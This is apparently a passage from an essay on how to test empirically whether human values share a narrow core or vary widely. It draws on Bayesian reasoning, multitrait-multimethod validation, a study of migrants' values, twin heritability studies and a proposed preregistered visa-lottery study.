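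One proposal is to study how people form their moral convictions. Researchers would question participants in detail before a retreat devoted to moral reflection, state their predictions in advance, and see whether people who started with similar views or ways of thinking reached similar conclusions. They would have to compare people who closely resembled one another at the start, because nobody can copy a person and have her reflect twice. The retreats could be held within one social movement or outside it. Participants from a single movement would arrive with many of the same ideas about how to reflect and would be surrounded by people whose approval they wanted, so agreement among people from different backgrounds would be stronger evidence of convergence.

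## Which observations could separate a shared core from broad diversity

Stating predictions before a study, as the proposed retreats would require, helps only if rival views predict different results. "Humans share a core of values" and "human values are diverse" are too vague to yield such predictions, because each covers several possibilities.

### Four hypotheses

Suppose that a person judges an option by adding up how much it offers of each thing she values for its own sake:

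attraction of an option = sum over her values of (weight of the value × amount she expects)

The weights are her priorities, and what she expects depends on her beliefs and circumstances. Four hypotheses could then explain why people choose differently:

- *Shared priorities*: everyone values the same things with nearly the same weights, and only beliefs and circumstances differ.
- *Different weights*: everyone values the same things, but some people care much more than others about, say, obedience.
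- *Different values*: some people give no weight at all to things that others value for their own sake.
- *No stable values*: a person's weights change so much with the wording, the setting or the day that no single set of weights describes her.

| Hypothesis | When beliefs are corrected | When circumstances change | When people must make trade-offs | When researchers switch methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
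| Shared priorities | Differences nearly vanish | People in the same conditions choose alike | Everyone accepts similar terms | All methods find people alike |
| Different weights | Differences shrink, then stop shrinking | Differences survive in the same conditions | Everyone trades, but on different terms | Methods agree on who cares more |
| Different values | Differences shrink, then stop shrinking | Differences survive in the same conditions | Some people give up nothing for what others prize | Methods agree on who doesn't care |
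| No stable values | Answers shift unpredictably | Answers follow the setting | Terms depend on wording and order | Methods disagree about the same person |

If people still disagree after their factual beliefs are corrected, that can be evidence against shared priorities, but it can't show whether they weigh the same values differently or hold different values. Trade-offs can roughly distinguish the two. Suppose Ines would give up to an hour of her free time to spare a stranger an hour of pain, Omar would give up to six minutes, and Lena would give none. If all three agree about how bad the pain is and are sure that their sacrifice will prevent it, Ines gives strangers' pain ten times as much weight as Omar does, relative to free time. Lena may give it no weight, or, if the smallest sacrifice on offer is one minute, she may care too little to give up that minute.

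More than one hypothesis may be true. People might share priorities about their children, weigh freedom and obedience differently, and have no stable view on how many people should exist.

The essay *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* goes further than the hypothesis of no stable values by denying that people have a set of true values to be discovered. Any list of someone's values depends on the interpreter's choices, such as what to do when the person says different things at different times. If so, two researchers could study the same people, make different choices and both be right. They can still test a claim about values if they agree on those choices before they see the data.

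### How much a shared bias costs

Bayes' theorem gives the effect of an observation on the odds between two hypotheses:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the observation under one / probability under the other)

Suppose a survey finds similar answers around the world, and that this result has a probability of 90% if people share a core of values and 30% if their values are diverse. The result then favours a shared core by 3 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give the shared core a probability of 75%.

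But people everywhere may want to seem kind, which could make their answers similar even if their values differ. If this raises the probability of similar answers under broad diversity to 0.8, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and similar answers raise the probability of a shared core only from 50% to 53%.

A second survey with the same bias adds almost no evidence, because people who hid their differences in the first will probably hide them again. If similar answers in the second survey have a probability of 0.98 under a shared core and 0.96 under diversity, finding them multiplies the odds of a shared core by only 1.02. Two unbiased surveys with independent errors would have multiplied the odds by 9.

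A researcher who suspects that people want to look alike should learn more from a survey that finds them different than from one that finds them alike, because the bias weakens evidence of disagreement less. For example, if different answers had a probability of 0.1 under a shared core and 0.2 under diversity, they would still favour diversity by 2 to 1. A bias towards exaggerating differences would have the opposite effect.

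### Several traits and several methods

Researchers can escape a shared bias by combining methods that go wrong for different reasons, which social scientists call triangulation. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to check whether this has worked. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and calculate the correlation between every pair of scores. The resulting matrix should meet four conditions:

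1. Scores for the same trait from different methods correlate well above zero.
2. These correlations are higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They are also higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method researchers use.

Campbell and Fiske apply these conditions to 1934 data on schoolchildren. Classmates rated each child's character, and the children took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The table shows the correlations for two of the traits.

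| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | | |
| Courtesy, test | 0.13 | 0.14 | |
| Honesty, test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but at only 0.12 with the test of honesty. Random error explains part of the low correlation with the test, which had a reliability of only 0.38 for honesty, but correcting for error in both measures raises the correlation only to about 0.22. The classmates may mostly have recorded whether they liked a child, in which case the 0.74 is weak evidence that honest children are courteous.

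A similar study of values could measure concern for strangers and respect for obedience with a questionnaire, reports from friends, and choices that cost the participant something. These methods are not fully independent, since someone who wants to look generous may exaggerate on the questionnaire and also behave generously in front of friends. Campbell and Fiske regard independence as a matter of degree. If k methods have equally large errors that correlate with one another at r, then:

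error variance of their average = error variance of one method × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Three methods with unrelated errors reduce the error variance to a third. If their errors correlate at 0.8, it falls only to 87%.

A matrix that met all four conditions would be strong evidence against the hypothesis that people have no stable values. One that failed them would be harder to interpret, because the methods might be poor, as the word-association test probably was. Even a perfect matrix wouldn't show how far apart people's values are, because correlations ignore the size of gaps. To measure that, researchers also need a common unit, such as the minutes that Ines and Omar would give up.

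### What happens to migrants

Migration changes people's circumstances far more than an experiment could. Rudnev (2013), in *Value Adaptation to a New Social Environment*, analysed European Social Survey data on 11,220 people who lived in one of 34 countries and were born in another. He grouped Schwartz's values into four broad categories and estimated how much of the variation in migrants' answers was associated with their country of birth and how much with their country of residence.

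| Values | Share that goes with country of birth | Share that goes with country of residence |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change, such as self-direction | 2% | 12% |
| Conservation, such as tradition and conformity | 2% | 14% |
| Self-transcendence, such as benevolence | 2% | 6% |
| Self-enhancement, such as power | 2% | 5% |

On an index of self-expression, which includes trust, happiness and attitudes to homosexuality, the shares were 4% for country of birth and 25% for country of residence. Rudnev had expected country of birth to matter more.

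He also compared migrants' values with those of natives still living in each country. If two migrants come from the same country but live in countries whose natives differ by one point on conservation, the migrants differ by about 0.91 points. If they live in the same country but come from countries whose natives differ by one point, they differ by only about 0.30 points.

The published version, *Value Adaptation Among Intra-European Migrants* (2014), concludes that migrants' values are highly likely to change after they move. But the survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show that anyone changed. People who value independence may choose to move to countries where others value it too. Migrants also usually answered in the same language as their new neighbours, so quirks of translation could make the two groups look alike.

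Rudnev responds to the concern that migrants choose countries that suit them by saying that over 90% of his sample moved before they were 15, so their families chose for them. That figure is doubtful because, as he describes his rule for sorting migrants, nobody over 35 can count as having moved after 15, even if they arrived at 45. Over four fifths of the sample were over 30. If many of them moved as adults, the results could mean that values change well after childhood, or that these migrants chose countries that suited them.

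The rule also makes it hard to trust his comparison of people who moved before and after age 15. Among the 563 people he counted as moving after 15, the values of the birth country had no statistically significant effect, although these people should have spent the longest absorbing them. Rudnev calls this counterintuitive and suggests that the small sample may explain it.

Migrants may have adapted even though the length of their stay made no significant difference to average scores. Adaptation would make migrants more traditional in traditional countries and less traditional in others, so the changes could cancel out in the average. A better test would be whether migrants who have stayed longer have scores closer to those of the people around them.

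The reference-group effect can't explain Rudnev's finding that migrants' scores were close to those of their new neighbours. Someone who moves from a strict country to a relaxed one and compares herself with her new neighbours should rate herself as stricter than before, which would push her score away from theirs.

These findings are evidence against one version of the hypothesis of different values, in which people acquire their nation's values as children and keep them for life. They don't separate the other possibilities. A migrant who stops insisting on obedience may have the same priorities in a place where children need less protection, may now give obedience less weight, or may only be saying what her new neighbours approve of. Between 84% and 93% of the variation in the four broad categories was associated with neither the migrants' country of origin nor their new country, so migrants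 who share both countries still differ widely.

### What twins show

Twin studies ask why people in one society differ. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins share their surroundings to the same extent, their correlations give rough estimates of three sources of variation:

genes = 2 × (identical twins' correlation − fraternal twins' correlation)

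shared surroundings = 2 × fraternal twins' correlation − identical twins' correlation

everything else = 1 − identical twins' correlation

*Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* (Schermer, Feather and colleagues, 2008) reports on 690 Australian twins aged 18 to 33. Their scores on universalism correlated at 0.35 for identical twins and 0.19 for fraternal twins. The formulas attribute 32% of the variation to genes, 3% to shared surroundings and 65% to everything else, including random error. The full statistical model gave almost the same figures.

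Estimated heritability, the share of variation between people that is due to genetic differences, ranged from 0% for achievement to 38% for conformity across the ten values. The estimates are imprecise, and for seven of the ten values the data are compatible with no genetic influence. Scores on nearly all the values rose and fell together, as they would if some people tended to give higher ratings whatever the value. If that habit is partly genetic, it may have raised the estimates.

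Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, subtracted each person's average rating, which removes the habit of rating all values high or low. They measured eight of Schwartz's values in 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and in the twins' parents. After they corrected for unreliable answers, genes accounted for an average of 37% of the variation, and influences that the twins did not share accounted for 50%. Parents' values, apart from shared genes, accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their children's values.

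*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviews all published twin studies of values. Statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the environment that family members share generally mattered less than genes. This range probably overstates the influence of genes, because small studies reach significance only when their estimates happen to be high.

Twin studies may overestimate heritability more generally. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* compares them with studies that measure gene variants directly. For behavioural problems, the heritability estimate is 6% in the direct studies and 58% in twin studies. The gap doesn't show which figure is right, because both methods have weaknesses. Direct studies can miss rare variants. In twin studies, parents and friends may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and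 the effects of that treatment would then be counted as genetic.

Even accurate heritability estimates would not show whether human values form a narrow cluster, because heritability measures the share of variation that comes from genetic differences, not how large that variation is. Nearly everyone has ten fingers because of their genes, yet most differences in number come from accidents, so the heritability is low. Evolution could likewise have given everyone the same concern for their children, whatever the heritability of the remaining differences.

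Twin studies are most useful as evidence against the hypothesis that people have no stable values. If people made up their answers at random, identical twins would not resemble each other more than fraternal twins do. The results also weaken the case that all differences in values come from upbringing. But they can't show whether people share priorities or weight them differently, because genes can affect beliefs too. Identical twins may both value tradition, for example, because both are inclined to believe in God. Schermer and colleagues cite a study in which the heritability of religious interests, attitudes and values averaged around 50%.

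The studies also do not conflict with Rudnev's finding that the country where people live affects their values. All the German children grew up in Germany, so an influence that affected them all equally would not show up as a difference between them.

### Can any result count against a shared core?

A father might refuse to let his daughter marry outside their religion. A defender of shared priorities could say the father fears for her soul. If the father loses his faith but still refuses, the defender could say the father is afraid of what the neighbours will think. If the family then moves to a city where nobody knows them and he refuses again, the defender could say the father wants to keep the family together, as everyone does.

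Each explanation could be true, but critics can call the claim unfalsifiable because someone who may always add another explanation can't lose the argument. The defender first treated the refusal as a means to some other end, then described that end so broadly that everyone shares it. At the broadest level, all people "pursue what matters to them", including both a nurse and a torturer.

An opponent can cheat in the opposite way, by describing values so narrowly that Maria's concern for her children and Ahmed's concern for his count as different values.

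Both tactics conflict with Bayes' theorem, because a hypothesis that fits agreement and disagreement equally well gains no support from either. A defender who would have explained away a large gap between countries therefore can't cite a small gap as evidence.

The charge is fair against the claim that some undiscovered belief must explain every difference. It doesn't apply to a claim that states in advance which differences would refute it. The following rule, agreed by both sides before they collect any data, would do this:

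1. *Describe each value at a fixed level.* A description counts only if people who have never met a participant can use it to predict her choices in new cases. "Sparing strangers pain" passes this test, but "wanting what is good" does not. Concern for one's own children counts as one value that parents can share, and concern for other people's children counts as another.
2. *List the possible explanations.* Both sides write down every belief and further end that they think could explain a difference. A difference counts as instrumental only if it shrinks when researchers correct the belief or provide the further end in another way. Nobody may add to the list afterwards.
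3. *Define a deep difference.* Two people differ deeply if, with the same relevant beliefs and a guaranteed outcome, one will give up at least ten times as much as the other for the same thing. The difference must appear with two different methods and again a month later.
4. *Set the verdict.* Priorities are narrow if fewer than 10% of random pairs of people differ deeply on the average value, and broad if more than 50% do. Anything in between is undecided.

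Suppose the amounts people will give up follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of s powers of ten. Then:

share of pairs who differ deeply = 2Φ(−1 / (s√2))

The share is 10% when s is about 0.43, meaning two thirds of people are within a factor of 2.7 of the typical person. It is 50% when s is about 1.05, meaning two thirds are within a factor of 11. This scale can't include people who give up nothing, so researchers would count them separately. If more than 5% of people refuse every trade with both methods, that would support the hypothesis of different values.

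The thresholds are partly arbitrary, and someone could reasonably prefer a factor of five. A defender can still believe that an unlisted explanation will turn up, but would need a new study to test it. Until that study is done, the old result counts against the defender's view.

### A study that follows the rule

A preregistered study, in which researchers publish their predictions and methods of analysis before they collect the data, could follow people who apply for visas that a country awards by lottery. Winners and losers all wanted to move, so a later difference between them would not come from the kind of people who choose to migrate. Researchers can also measure values before anyone leaves, as Yijälä, Lönnqvist and colleagues (2012) did with 229 people who might move from Russia to Finland in *Values as predictors of anticipated socio-cultural adaptation among potential migrants*.

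Before the lottery, the researchers would measure six values in applicants from several countries. Applicants would choose the most and least important values from short lists, and two friends would describe each applicant's priorities. Applicants would also sacrifice real time or money for guaranteed results, such as doing an hour of dull work to pay for a stranger's pain relief. They would make these sacrifices in private, so that a wish to impress friends could not affect all three methods.

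The researchers would then ask about every belief on the agreed list. A random half of the participants would receive accurate information about those beliefs, and everyone would repeat the choices a month later. Winners and losers would repeat them again after one year and five years. Bilingual participants would answer in a randomly chosen language, to show how much of any change comes from the wording.

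Each hypothesis could fail. If the differences between people almost disappeared once their beliefs matched, the study would support shared priorities. If the differences persisted and all three methods picked out the same people as caring most about obedience, the study would support the view that people give the same values different weights, or that they hold different values if enough of them refused every trade. If the terms a person accepted changed from month to month as much as they differed between people, it would seem doubtful that people have stable values. If winners came to make different sacrifices from losers even when their beliefs and the outcomes were the same, living in a new country would probably have changed the weights they give their values.

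The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between winners and losers, researchers need about 16/d² people in each group, or 400 for a d of 0.2. If only half of the winners actually moved, the average difference between the groups would fall to 0.1 and each group would need 1,600 people. Many participants would also drop out over five years. The results would apply most directly to people who want to emigrate, who may be less attached to their country's customs than those who never apply.

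Such a study could show whether people's measured priorities are narrow, but not whether human values are narrow compared with those of other possible minds, because it would sample only humans. Narrowness after reflection is the only kind that no current observation can test, because even a participant who has corrected a dozen beliefs and reconsidered her choices for five years has not heard most of the arguments that might change her mind.
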